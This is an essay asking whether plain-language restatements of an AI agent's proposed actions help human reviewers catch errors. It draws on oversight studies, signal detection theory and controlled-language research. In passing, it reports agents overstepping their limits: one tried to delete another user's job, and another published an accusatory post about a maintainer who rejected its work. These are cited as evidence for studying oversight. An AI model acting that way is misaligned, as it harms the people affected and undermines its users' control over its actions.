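# Does restating an action in simple language expose flawed reasoning?

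## The practice, the argument for it, and how to tell whether it works

Restating an action in simple language means describing it again in short, common words before carrying it out, including what will happen and why. The writer may be a person or an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can run commands, send messages or delete files by itself. The restatement may help the writer, who has to find the words, or a reviewer, who reads them and decides whether the action may go ahead. Some software already does this, such as Awesome Copilot's *noob mode*, a plugin for GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. For every permission request, it explains in plain English what Copilot would do, why, and how risky it is. It also includes a glossary of more than 100 technical terms.

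Suppose a company asks an AI agent to remove the test accounts that its engineers made in 2025 to try out the software. The agent proposes "batch deprovisioning of legacy non-production identities" and waits for approval. A plain version might read: "I will erase every account made in 2025 whose name has 'test' in it. There are 412. They cannot be brought back." Another plain version might read: "I will remove old accounts we do not need."

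If a real customer named Testa opened an account in 2025, the agent's rule would delete it along with the dummy accounts. Only the longest of the three wordings reveals that rule. "Accounts we do not need" is plain English, but it assumes that every account on the list is disposable, which is the point in doubt. "Non-production identities" makes the same assumption in technical language.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a user who told an agent "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Restating the action simply as "I will cancel your job" would not have exposed that risk.

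A restatement can cut down three things: the vocabulary, the length and the content. People tend to run them together under the word "simple". The technical proposal above has 6 words, the vague plain one 9 and the specific plain one 22, so the version that exposes the mistake has the easier vocabulary and is also by far the longest. A fourth wording helps to separate the words from the content:

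| | Leaves out the rule | Gives the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Technical words | "batch deprovisioning of legacy non-production identities" | "hard-delete user records: creation year 2025, name contains 'test', n = 412, no backup" |
| Plain words | "I will remove old accounts we do not need" | "I will erase every account made in 2025 whose name has 'test' in it..." |

An engineer could find the Testa problem in either wording that states the rule. The specific plain version differs from the original jargon in both wording and content, so comparing them can't show which difference exposed the problem.

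The mix-up occurs in practice. In *Make Reason Messages Human-Readable in Terminal Command Confirmations*, a user of the code editor Cursor objects to an approval prompt that reads "Not in allowlist: top -c -b -n 1, head -50" and would prefer "Checking server load as you requested". That is much easier to read, but it omits the command, and "as you requested" asserts what the reader is supposed to check. Software practitioners seem to want more than that. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, found that they care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. The specific version of the account deletion addresses both concerns.

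### Where the mistake enters

Three kinds of error matter here, each arising at a different point. A *misunderstanding* is a wrong goal, as when the company wanted the accounts switched off and the agent sets out to erase them. A *faulty inference* is a wrong step from the goal to the plan. In the Testa case, for example, the agent has the right goal but a bad rule for reaching it. *Faulty execution* is an action that differs from the plan, as when the plan covers accounts from 2025 but the command also deletes accounts from 2026.

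A restatement exposes some of the three better than others. A writer who has misunderstood the goal can restate the wrong goal clearly, and only someone who knows the right one will object. Faulty execution is even harder to expose, because a restatement written from the plan will describe the plan correctly even though the command does something else.

Existing counts of agent failures don't use these categories. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 261 of 695 cases as "boundary violation", where the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In one, a maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent looked him up and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) reports shares of 7.5% for actions outside the scope of the task and 4.2% for consequential or hard-to-reverse steps taken without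 asking. These figures show that the problem is common, but not how much of it a restatement could prevent, since an agent that deletes too much may have had the wrong goal, the wrong rule or the wrong command.

### The argument in five premises

The case for restating actions in simple language, spelled out, goes like this:

1. The limit on words removes terms that can stand in for missing steps.
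2. A writer who must supply those steps notices which are missing.
3. A reader sees gaps and mismatches that the original wording hid.
4. The reader knows what was wanted, and has the time and attention to compare.
5. The restatement describes the action that will be carried out.

Premises 1 and 2 concern the writer, and they could be enough to catch some errors. An agent that has to write "whose name has 'test' in it" might correct the rule before anyone reads it. For a reviewer to catch an error, premises 3, 4 and 5 must all hold.

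The vague plain version already casts doubt on premise 1. A restricted vocabulary, which limits the writer to a fixed list of common words, would exclude "deprovisioning" but allow "old" and "need", which can hide a missing step just as well. So the rule probably has to require specific details as well as common words. Premise 2 rests mostly on an analogy with the illusion of explanatory depth. People tend to overestimate how well they can explain how something works, and this overestimate often shrinks once they try. Whether anything similar happens in a language model is still an open question. For a model, "noticing" can only mean that its next output corrects the plan.

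On premise 3, there is at least good evidence that an action's original wording can hide its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. This doesn't show that a plainer prompt would have saved the files. In 80 of the reports, the actions were approved automatically, so better wording would not have helped because no prompt appeared. Some users turn on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

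That is already premise 4, which looks like the weakest of the five. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the overseer is to identify them, and how well the available interventions work. They also list time and resources among the conditions for oversight. A restatement at most makes errors more detectable, and it may use up some of the overseer's time. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found that four relied, at least some of the time, on frequent requests for approval. They warn that people who feel overwhelmed by prompts often grant too much. Replacing 6 words with 22 in every prompt gives users more to read.

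Premise 4 can fail even when the wording is good. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people without a software background approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. The descriptions were plain and named the data, recipient or amount involved, but 12 of the 34 people approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, which the task had not called for. Some of them may have wanted it deleted, which would still count as an error because Yan scores decisions against the task and not against each person's wishes. The study shows that a plain description isn't always enough to stop an unrequested deletion, but not whether a technical one would have done worse, because everyone read plain descriptions.

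Premise 5 is that the restatement is faithful, meaning that it describes what will be done and the reasons that led to it. An action can still differ from its restatement. In aviation, a pilot repeats an instruction aloud so that the controller can catch a mishearing, but the pilot may then do something else. In the account example, the number 412 ties the description to the action if the software takes it from the same search that will select the accounts for deletion. If the language model merely writes the number, someone has to check that too.

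### Telling better judgement from more objecting

If reviewers stop more flawed actions after restatements are introduced, they may have become better at telling flawed actions from sound ones, which is called *discrimination*, or they may have become readier to object to everything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, separates the two effects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI.

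The theory assumes that every proposal arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Flawed proposals arouse more on average, but the amounts vary in two overlapping bell curves, and the reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures discrimination. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell the two apart at all. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the formula:

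d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H, the hit rate, is the share of flawed actions that the reviewer stops. F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of sound actions that the reviewer stops. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve (NORM.S.INV in a spreadsheet). The reviewer's threshold is measured separately, by c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], and a lower c means the reviewer objects more readily.

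Take 100 proposed actions, of which 10 are flawed and 90 sound:

| The reviewer stops | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 flawed, 9 sound | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.253 | −1.282 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| 6 flawed, 9 sound | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.253 | −1.282 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| 6 flawed, 27 sound | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.253 | −0.524 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

If restatements help a reviewer catch 6 errors instead of 4 while still stopping 9 sound actions, the reviewer's judgement has improved. If the number of sound actions stopped rises from 9 to 27, the reviewer's judgement has got worse, even though it catches more errors. A reviewer whose d′ (a measure of how well it tells flawed actions from sound ones) stayed at 1.03 could have caught the same 6 errors by lowering its threshold for stopping an action, and would have stopped about 20 sound actions. Telling the reviewer to be stricter would have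 taken less work than using restatements.

Counting correct decisions doesn't solve the problem. The reviewer who stops 4 of the 10 flawed actions and 9 of the 90 sound ones is right 85 times out of 100, while someone who approves everything unread is right 90 times. Wixted gives a case in which two people score 84% and 74% correct but have the same d′, 2.0, because they differ only in how readily they say yes.

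Studies have found shifts in threshold without better discrimination. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people, given various kinds of AI help, whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. When the AI gave a recommendation, with or without an explanation, people needed less evidence to say yes than people without AI did. The design of the help had no significant effect on d′ or overall accuracy. *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports something similar in language models judging misinformation. On one small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, several kinds of preparatory message, including an unrelated one, moved c towards scepticism by 0.28 to 0.33 and barely changed discrimination. If an unrelated message can make a judge more sceptical, a rise in objections after a restatement is weak evidence that the restatement revealed anything.

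This is why a study has to report both how many unrequested actions people block and how many required ones they let through. Yan reports that people who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and let 94.1% of the required ones through, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 for the group as a whole. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly argues that, in tests of people who check AI output, a score based only on caught errors rewards suspicion.

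How strict a reviewer ought to be is a separate matter, and it depends on the stakes. The same paper gives the rule: object when the signs of trouble are likelier to come from a flawed action than from a sound one by a factor of at least

(share sound ÷ share flawed) × (stakes of a needless stop ÷ stakes of a missed error).

With 90 sound actions to 10 flawed ones, and a missed error mattering as much as a needless stop, the factor is 9, so the reviewer should let most doubts pass. If a missed error matters 30 times as much, which is plausible for a deletion that nobody can reverse, the factor falls to 0.3 and the reviewer should object on slight grounds. Stopping 27 sound actions might then be acceptable, but that wouldn't show that the restatement helped.

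When there are few flawed actions, a reviewer may well catch all or none of them, and d′ can't be calculated because z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add one half to the number of hits and one to the number of flawed actions, so that 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, and to correct false alarms the same way. Small samples also make d′ very noisy. The first two d′ values in the table above each have a standard error of about 0.44, so a test with 100 actions, 10 of them flawed, would be too small to reliably distinguish 1.03 from 1.53. The formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, but Wixted notes that in real data they often aren't.

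Confidence needs its own measure. *Calibration* is how closely a person's confidence matches how often that person is right. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives the example of someone who believes they got 75% of the answers right, and did. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, stress that calibration is distinct from the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, and that researchers often conflate the two. If 90 of 100 actions are sound, a reviewer who approves them all and feels 90% sure each time is perfectly calibrated but misses all 10 flawed actions.

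The reviewer who stops 4 flawed and 9 sound actions approves the other 87, of which 81 (93%) are sound. A well-calibrated reviewer would be 93% confident in those approvals. If restatements raise that confidence to 99% but the reviewer still stops the same 13 actions, d′ stays at 1.03 and calibration gets worse, although the reviewer might well report that the plain wording helped.

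## What a restricted vocabulary makes a writer say

In 1930 Charles Ogden created Basic English, a version of the language with only 850 words, to make communication easier. George Orwell wrote in his column in the British weekly *Tribune* on 18 August 1944 that translating high-sounding phrases into Basic often deflates them. He added that he had been told any meaningless statement in Basic is obviously meaningless. This is close to premise 1, that a limit on words removes terms that can stand in for missing steps.

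Orwell's evidence was a single sentence, "He little knew the fate that lay in store for him", which a Basic expert translated for him as "He was far from certain what was going to happen". Orwell found the translation less impressive but thought it meant the same. Friedman, in *Orwell*, objects that the original implies that something important and surprising will happen to the man, and the translation doesn't. Friedman is right, since the Basic version could describe someone waiting for a late bus. The loss would matter in a restatement, because it would remove a warning that the original gave.

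A longer translation does better. In "Politics and the English Language", Orwell rewrote a verse of Ecclesiastes as bad modern prose, turning "the race is not to the swift" into a remark about "success or failure in competitive activities". Hurst (2024), in *Good, Modern and Basic English*, compares this parody with Samuel Hooke's translation of the same verse into Basic. The parody drops the race, the battle and the bread, while Hooke's translation keeps the war and the bread but replaces the race with a "reward".

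The best example for premise 1 dates from 1908, when G. K. Chesterton recommended stating opinions in words of one syllable, in a passage that Rhizome's *school o' rock [monosyllabic remix]* reprints. He wrote that people can talk for hours about the "social utility of the indeterminate sentence" (a prison term with no fixed end) and hardly think at all. His short version sends Jones to gaol and wants "Brown to say when Jones shall come out", so a reader can ask who Brown is and why he should decide. But Chesterton chose to name a decision-maker, and using short words didn't require it. "They should hold Jones till he is fit to go free" also has only one-syllable words, and it leaves out who judges Jones's fitness.

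*Orwell as linguist* (Crystal, 2016) recounts Orwell's attack on the word "pacification" as a cover for bombing villages. But "We brought peace to the villages" would hide the bombing just as well, in words a child knows. Orwell exposed the euphemism by listing what happened to the people, the cattle and the huts. Crystal also doubts that short words can always replace long ones, because "romantic", "maudlin" and "dreamy" are all shorter than "sentimental" but none means quite the same thing.

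A plain version can also be more definite than its original. The Plain English website translates a sentence that begins "High-quality learning environments are a necessary precondition" as "Children need good schools if they are to learn properly". Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson (2016), in *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension*, object that a learning environment needn't be a school, and that the translation loses the idea of an ongoing process. The plain sentence is easier to dispute, as premise 1 would predict, but the original writer may not have meant schools. An agent that restates a vague plan could also add a detail that the plan doesn't contain, and the reviewer would then be checking a clear description of a different plan.

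### Barring the word in dispute

Philosophers have a version of the idea that bans only the word that may be causing trouble. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls it the method of elimination. He designed it for arguments in which two people may agree on the facts and differ only about language. His opening case comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing in front of, beside and behind it.

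The method has three steps:

1. Ban the suspect word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word over which the two people still disagree about the facts, and which captures part of their original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute wasn't only about the word. If there is none, it probably was.

People who disagree over whether Pluto is a planet may find nothing left to argue about once they drop the word "planet", whereas people who disagree over whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree over whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife.

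A reviewer who approves an action agrees with the writer, so there may seem to be no dispute to examine. Chalmers points out, however, that agreement can be merely verbal too. Return to the company that wants its test accounts removed, and the agent whose rule also catches a customer named Testa. Both would agree to the sentence "the agent should remove the test accounts". Chalmers's "subscript gambit" replaces a contested term with numbered ones, one for each meaning:

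- test account₁: an account that the engineers made to try out the software
- test account₂: an account made in 2025 with "test" in its name

If the company is asked whether the agent may erase every test account₂, it should say no, because Testa has one. Asking this exposes the mistake, but only after somebody has become suspicious of an ordinary phrase and written down what the agent means by it.

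Eliezer Yudkowsky gives similar advice in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), named after the party game in which players must describe a word without saying it. In his example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. When they have to explain themselves without the word "sound", Albert describes acoustic vibrations and Barry describes auditory experiences, so they no longer disagree. The exercise can also reveal a hidden disagreement. Yudkowsky guesses that futurists who all expect "artificial intelligence" within thirty years would disagree if they had to describe what they expect to see. He warns against replacing the banned word with a short synonym or a new label, since either can hide the same confusion.

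In the tree example, a writer limited to common words could use "sound", which caused the confusion, but not "acoustic vibrations", which cleared it up. So premise 1 is at best half right about which words to remove, since a writer sometimes needs a rare word to supply the missing step.

Elimination fails when the language has no other way to express the concept. Chalmers calls this *vocabulary exhaustion*. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, banning it would leave people with moral disagreements they couldn't state. He thinks such cases are rare in English and arise only for especially primitive concepts. In his slides on *Primitive Concepts*, he considers candidates including words for place, time, cause, logic and mathematics.

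A writer limited to a thousand words will run out of ways to express an idea much sooner than one who can use all of English, and the words the list may lack are those that state reasons and exceptions. If a writer can't put a plan into the permitted words, the plan may be confused or the list may be too small, so a reviewer shouldn't treat the failure alone as proof of bad reasoning.

### Four sets of working rules

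Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic *xkcd*, created *Up-Goer Five* as a joke, labelling a diagram of the Saturn V moon rocket using only the thousand most common English words. Yirka (2013) reports in *'Up-Goer Five' text editor restricts writers to 1000 most commonly used words* that the geneticist Theo Sanderson then built an editor that enforces the limit, and two bloggers challenged scientists to describe their jobs with it. The editor's list is called "the ten hundred" because "thousand" isn't on it.

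Ford (2021), in *Small words for big ideas*, had two doctoral students try the editor. One of them, Roshan Rao, writes algorithms that predict the structure and function of proteins from amino acid sequences. In his rewrite, a computer "reads directions and tells us what the parts should look like". Ford thinks this conveys more to most people, and it probably does. But "parts" could be almost anything in a cell, so a biologist looking for mistakes in the description would have less to check. The editor also rejected "structure" and "plant".

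Simplified Technical English is a standard used for aircraft maintenance manuals. ASD, the European aerospace and defence industry association, published the ninth issue in January 2025, with 53 writing rules, about 900 approved words and about 1,200 unapproved words with suggested alternatives. Each approved word has one meaning and one part of speech. In ASD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, "fall" means to move down by the force of gravity, not to decrease, and "start" replaces "begin", "commence" and "initiate". Writers may add the technical nouns and verbs of their own company or field, so a mechanic still reads the proper name of a part.

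Guy Steele, a computer scientist at Sun Microsystems, took another approach in a 1998 conference talk about how programming languages should grow. Futility Closet's *First Things First* (2018) quotes his rule that he could use any word of one syllable but had to define a longer word before using it. His definitions could use words he had already defined, so his vocabulary grew as he spoke. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern turned this rule into instructions for language models in the *Grow-Speech Specification*, then wrote the *Go-Speech Specification* (2026), which starts from a fixed list of words.

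| | Words free at the start | How a writer adds a word | Limit on meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Goer Five | The 1,000 commonest | Not possible | None |
| Simplified Technical English | About 900 | Use a technical noun or verb from the field | One meaning per word |
| Grow-Speech | All words of one syllable | Define it first | None |
| Go-Speech | 996 on a list | Define it first | Ordinary meaning, unless the writer defines another |

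The lists disagree about what counts as a common word. "Structure" and "plant", which Sanderson's editor rejects, are both among Go-Speech's 996.

### What researchers have measured

Only Simplified Technical English has been tested in several experiments. Jahchan and colleagues review five from 1995 to 1998, when it was called Simplified English. Each compared aircraft maintenance documents in Simplified English with versions in ordinary English. Two found significantly better comprehension overall with Simplified English, though in both only the harder documents benefited. The other three found no significant advantage. None found that readers were faster with Simplified English, and in one, people reading the easier documents took longer with it.

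Chervak, Drury and Ouellette tested 175 working technicians in *Simplified English for aircraft workcards* (1996), one of the two successes. The benefit was largest for difficult workcards and for people whose first language wasn't English. In *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures* (1998), Stewart tested 41 students from 21 countries, all non-native speakers, and found no significant overall difference. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because a study this small could easily miss a modest effect. Scores tended to be higher with Simplified English, and the weaker readers seemed to gain more.

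In *Language error in aviation maintenance*, Drury and Ma (2005) tested changes to documents with 254 maintenance staff in Chinese-speaking countries. Only translation into Chinese had a significant effect, making readers about 10% faster. English itself may have been the obstacle for readers like these.

People servicing a small engine made fewer errors with Simplified English instructions than with the original ones, but they made the most errors with a hybrid of the two. Partly applying a controlled language may therefore be worse than leaving the text alone.

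These experiments measured how well people understood or followed a procedure, not whether they noticed a flaw in it. The experiments also can't show that the word list caused any gain, because Simplified English changes grammar and sentence structure too.

Martel, Arguel and colleagues (2026) tested ten writing rules separately in *User-Centered Approach to Designing and Evaluating Controlled Languages in the Nuclear Industry*. They gave 89 French speakers, 55 of them nuclear engineers, instructions about nuclear plants and about cooking, written with and without each rule. The participants had to hold a three-digit number in memory as they read, which made it harder to fill gaps by guessing. Three rules improved accuracy for everyone: avoiding negatives, writing quantities in digits, and replacing ambiguous comparisons such as "more of X" with "X or more". Marking conditions explicitly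 with "if" and "otherwise" helped only with the cooking instructions, apparently because the engineers knew enough to resolve the ambiguity in the nuclear ones themselves. Limiting sentences to 25 words had no detectable effect.

None of the ten rules limits the writer to a list of common words, and three of the four rules that helped are about quantities or conditions. But each rule was tested on only about two nuclear and two cooking instructions, so some results may depend on the particular sentences.

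Cutting words can even slow people's responses. Jahchan and colleagues describe a 1976 NASA study in which Carol Simpson played spoken warnings to pilots, who responded about a second sooner to full sentences, such as "The fuel pressure is low", than to two-word warnings, such as "fuel low". In that example, the full sentence also gives more information, because "fuel low" could mean that the tank is nearly empty.

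### How models got round the one-syllable rule

Gwern tested Grow-Speech by having language models explain reinforcement learning, a way of training a program with rewards, to children. Five models drafted *Try, Score, Change*. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude 4.7 Opus helped combine the drafts, and Gwern lightly edited the result. Much of it reads well. For example, it describes a network's connections as jars of stones and a value estimate as a price tag.

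The definitions are weaker. REINFORCE, a standard training method, becomes "a rule that makes moves in runs that beat a base more apt". The method makes those moves more *likely*, but "likely" has two syllables, so the writer would have had to define it. "Apt" has one and needed no definition. Someone can be apt to do something, meaning likely to do it, but a "more apt" move is normally a more fitting one. Read that way, the definition is false, and a child would learn the wrong thing from it. The same text explains that after a win, the method also strengthens the connections behind a foolish move, which makes that move more likely but no more fitting.

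The *Grow-Speech Specification* includes another example, in a version of its own rules that GPT-5.5 Pro wrote in Grow-Speech. The original rules use the phrase "a Swiss AI researcher" to show how to introduce a name. The Grow-Speech version calls the same person "a Swiss sage", which uses shorter words but no longer gives his profession.

Gwern argues that models are too good at finding obscure or overloaded short words, which let them avoid defining terms, and that syllable count is a poor measure of difficulty. The scheme may still work for a cooperative author such as Steele. The instructions probably made the problem worse, since they advise paraphrasing any long word that the writer would use fewer than four times. All this rests on Gwern's reading of a few texts, not on tests with readers, but the fault in the definition of REINFORCE is plain enough without such tests.

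Gwern then gave GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude 4.7 Opus this critique and a list of common words, and asked them to rewrite the rules. The word list for the resulting Go-Speech omits "apt" but includes "chance" and "often", so a writer can say that the program will pick those moves more often.

Go-Speech also limits what the listed words may mean. Its *substitution test* replaces a word with its ordinary definition and checks whether the sentence still means the same thing. "Sharp" passes in "a sharp knife" but fails in "a sharp score", so the writer must define the new sense or choose another word. To a database engineer, "drop the table" means erasing a whole table of records. All three words are on the list, so checking only their spelling would not flag the phrase. Substituting their ordinary definitions gives "let a piece of furniture fall", and anyone who knows the command will see that it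 means something else.

Listeners can hear whether a word has one syllable, but few people could tell from memory whether it is on a list of 996 words. The specification's own worked example uses "through", "walls" and "state", which are not on the list. Software could catch those slips by looking up each word, but a person or another model would have to check the meanings.

### One deletion under the Go-Speech rules

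Suppose the company adds an exception to the account deletion, to spare any account with a recent login. The agent proposes:

The action would permanently delete 412 accounts from `users_prod`. These accounts were created in 2025, have "test" in their name, and have not been logged into within the last 30 days. There is no backup.

A writer following the Go-Speech rules would work through it roughly like this:

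1. "Delete" isn't on the list, but "remove" and "destroy" are. The rules accept either, though only "destroy" suggests that the accounts are gone for good.
2. "Account" isn't on the list. It is central to the plan, so the writer defines it, using only listed words.
3. `users_prod`, the name of the database, may stay as it is, because code is exempt. So are numbers in digits: 2025, 30 and 412.
4. "Test" is on the list, but only as the ordinary word. Replace it with "trial" and the sentence describes a different search, because the software looks for four letters and not for a meaning. The writer has to mark `test` as literal text.
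5. "Unless", "login" and "within" aren't on the list, so the exception becomes a separate sentence with "if".
6. "Backup" isn't on the list either, so the writer says what its absence means for the accounts.

The result might be:

> By **account** I mean a name that lets someone use our computer, and all that we keep with it. I will destroy every account in `users_prod` made in 2025 if its name has `test` in it. But I will keep an account if someone used it in the last 30 days. The total is 412. There is no way to get an account back.

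The proposal has grown from 24 words to 64, and 19 of them define a word that the reviewer almost certainly knows. The exercise might help at step 4, because a writer who has to separate the word "test" from the letters t-e-s-t has a fair chance of thinking of names that contain those letters. It would also help to state whether the search ignores capital letters, since that determines whether it matches the name Testa.

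Step 5, however, introduced an error. "Someone used it" is broader than "someone logged in". If a program reads data from an account every night without logging in, a reviewer could read the plain version and think the account is safe, but the agent would still erase it. The writer should keep the exact condition, `last_login` within 30 days, and put the plain explanation next to it.

The same goes for the other details that decide which accounts disappear. Each paraphrase on the right uses only listed words, apart from "account", which the writer has defined:

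| Detail | Keep verbatim | Permitted paraphrase that loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 412 | "several accounts" |
| Name of the database | `users_prod` | "our list" |
| Date condition | made in 2025 | "old accounts" |
| Name condition | contains `test` | "test accounts" |
| Exception | `last_login` within 30 days | "except if someone still needs it" |

The list lacks "because", "cause" and "reason", which a writer would normally use to tell the reviewer why the agent is taking an action. The writer can still explain using "so" and "since", but the rules make it awkward to give an explanation, which every restatement should include.

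Most of the details in the middle column contain digits or code, which the vocabulary rule exempts. The exemption is necessary, but it also allows a writer to mark the entire command as code and explain none of it.

A writer can also obey the rules without any code. Once "account" has a definition, the vague sentence "I will remove old accounts we do not need" passes the spelling check. It also passes the substitution test, because "old" and "need" have their ordinary meanings. To rule it out, the company would have to require the writer to state the date, the search text, the exception and the count.

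## How readers judge plain and technical explanations

"I will remove these accounts because they are due for removal" would pass most rules that require common words, but it gives no reason for the removal. It is a *circular explanation*, one that only repeats the fact it should explain. "These identities have reached end-of-lifecycle status and require deprovisioning" may be just as empty, but it sounds as if it were based on a policy. If the first half of premise 3 is right, a reviewer should be more likely to notice the missing reason in the plain sentence.

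Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, tested a similar question in nine experiments with 6,698 people. They wrote explanations of little-known scientific phenomena and asked laypeople to rate them from 1 to 7. In the first three experiments, the explanations were circular, *minimal* (giving part of the mechanism) or *complete* (giving each main step). Each had a plain version, a version with jargon added, and a version as long as the plain one but with jargon replacing some of its words.

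### Why crushed candy gives off light

One topic was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular answer in plain language was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light", which only restates the question.

With jargon substituted, the explanation became "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released". Visible electromagnetic waves are light, and charged leptons are a family of particles that includes electrons. The sentence doesn't mention candy or explain where the particles come from, what crushing has to do with them or how a collision makes light. The version with added jargon keeps the crushed candy and adds both technical phrases.

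A reader can question any step of the complete explanation: crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, the static electricity leads to discharges of energy, and some of that energy is absorbed and comes out again as visible light.

These are the average satisfaction ratings across the candy and two other topics, worked out from the published estimates:

| Explanation | Plain | Jargon added | Jargon substituted |
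|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | 3.49 | 3.21 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | 3.89 | 3.60 |
| Complete | 4.40 | 4.32 | 4.01 |

Adding jargon raised people's satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.68 points and made no detectable difference to the others. Extra length can't be the whole cause, because a version that replaced plain words with jargon was as short as the plain one and still raised satisfaction by 0.40 points, even though people found it 0.48 points harder to follow.

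Jargon made circular explanations harder to tell apart from complete ones. Complete explanations scored 1.59 points higher than circular ones in plain words, but only 0.83 points higher when jargon was added to both. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the gap in standard deviations (d′) was roughly 0.9 for the plain wording and 0.5 for the jargon. At those values, a reader who rejects one complete explanation in ten would reject about 34% of the circular ones in plain words and 20% of those with added jargon.

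That calculation is only a rough guide because it compares separate experiments and treats a low rating as an objection. But a later experiment that included both kinds of explanation found the same pattern. Added jargon raised satisfaction by 0.80 points for circular explanations and had no detectable effect on complete ones. This is fairly good evidence that plain wording helps readers tell circular explanations from complete ones, and doesn't just make them harder to please. It also suggests that such readers would still accept most empty explanations even in plain words.

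### How jargon seems to fill a gap

Cruz and Lombrozo think readers notice the gap in a plain circular explanation but assume that jargon fills it. One of their texts links scented candles to bladder cancer through "base excision repair", a way cells mend damaged DNA. A reader who doesn't know the term may take it for the missing step.

To test this, they asked 1,014 people to rate how large the gaps in an explanation were. Added jargon made the gaps in circular explanations seem smaller, and had a weaker effect on complete ones. Statistically, the smaller perceived gaps accounted for a little over half of the gain in satisfaction. People rated gaps and satisfaction on the same page, though, so the two ratings may partly reflect the same impression.

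Cruz and Lombrozo repeated the test with invented terms because the real jargon might have taught readers something. "Charged leptons collide" adds a claim about what happens inside the candy, and a reader who knows some physics could reasonably prefer it. In an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases, they changed "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" to "dryholysis and egenacidosis". People still found the circular explanations with jargon more satisfying and saw fewer gaps in them. The gain was only about half as large as with real terms (0.42 points), so real terms may contribute something extra.

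Jargon also made the writer seem more expert. That can't be the main reason satisfaction ratings rose for incomplete explanations, because jargon made the writers of complete explanations seem more expert too, and ratings for those explanations didn't rise.

Cruz and Lombrozo point out that readers who respond this way aren't necessarily irrational, because they may treat an unfamiliar term as a placeholder for something that experts understand. This is sensible for someone reading about chemistry but a bad habit in a reviewer, whose job is to check. When a language model wrote the term, there may also be no expert who knows what it means.

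### Two remedies

Cruz and Lombrozo tried two ways of making readers notice the gap, both borrowed from research on the illusion of explanatory depth.

Asking readers a follow-up question that only the complete explanation would answer reduced the advantage of jargon in circular explanations from about 0.95 points to 0.55. People who had read about candles, for instance, had to spend at least 30 seconds on the question of how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate.

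In another experiment, 512 people rated four circular explanations, two plain and two with jargon. They then explained the same four phenomena in their own words and rated the originals again. Satisfaction with the jargon versions fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain ones rose by 0.13. People now saw larger gaps in the jargon versions but not in the plain ones, presumably because they had already noticed the gaps in the plain ones.

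Jargon still kept about half of its advantage. Neither experiment had a comparison group that only waited and then rated the texts again, so some of the drop may come from readers forgetting the wording.

Writing explanations also changed people's opinion of their own ability. Before writing, they expected others to think better of their explanations if they had read jargon than if they had read plain text. After writing, their expectations fell by 0.42 points for the jargon topics and rose by 0.17 points for the plain ones. Among people whose answers the researchers judged good enough to analyse, 78% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained no jargon.

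Another 421 people rated these explanations. They gave the ones that kept the jargon 0.92 points more than those written after plain text, so jargon impressed the new readers too. Writers who had dropped the jargon predicted their ratings poorly. The correlation between forecast and rating was 0.06 before they wrote and 0.16 afterwards. Cruz and Lombrozo describe this as better calibration, but the increase is small. They had also predicted that people would overrate their own explanations after reading jargon, but people underrated them in every condition.

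In the account deletion example, the reviewer would have to carry out either remedy, not the agent. A reviewer who had to write down why 412 accounts should be deleted might well notice that the agent had given no reason, but few people would do this for every prompt. Answering one specific question, such as "What rule picks out these accounts?", would take less time.

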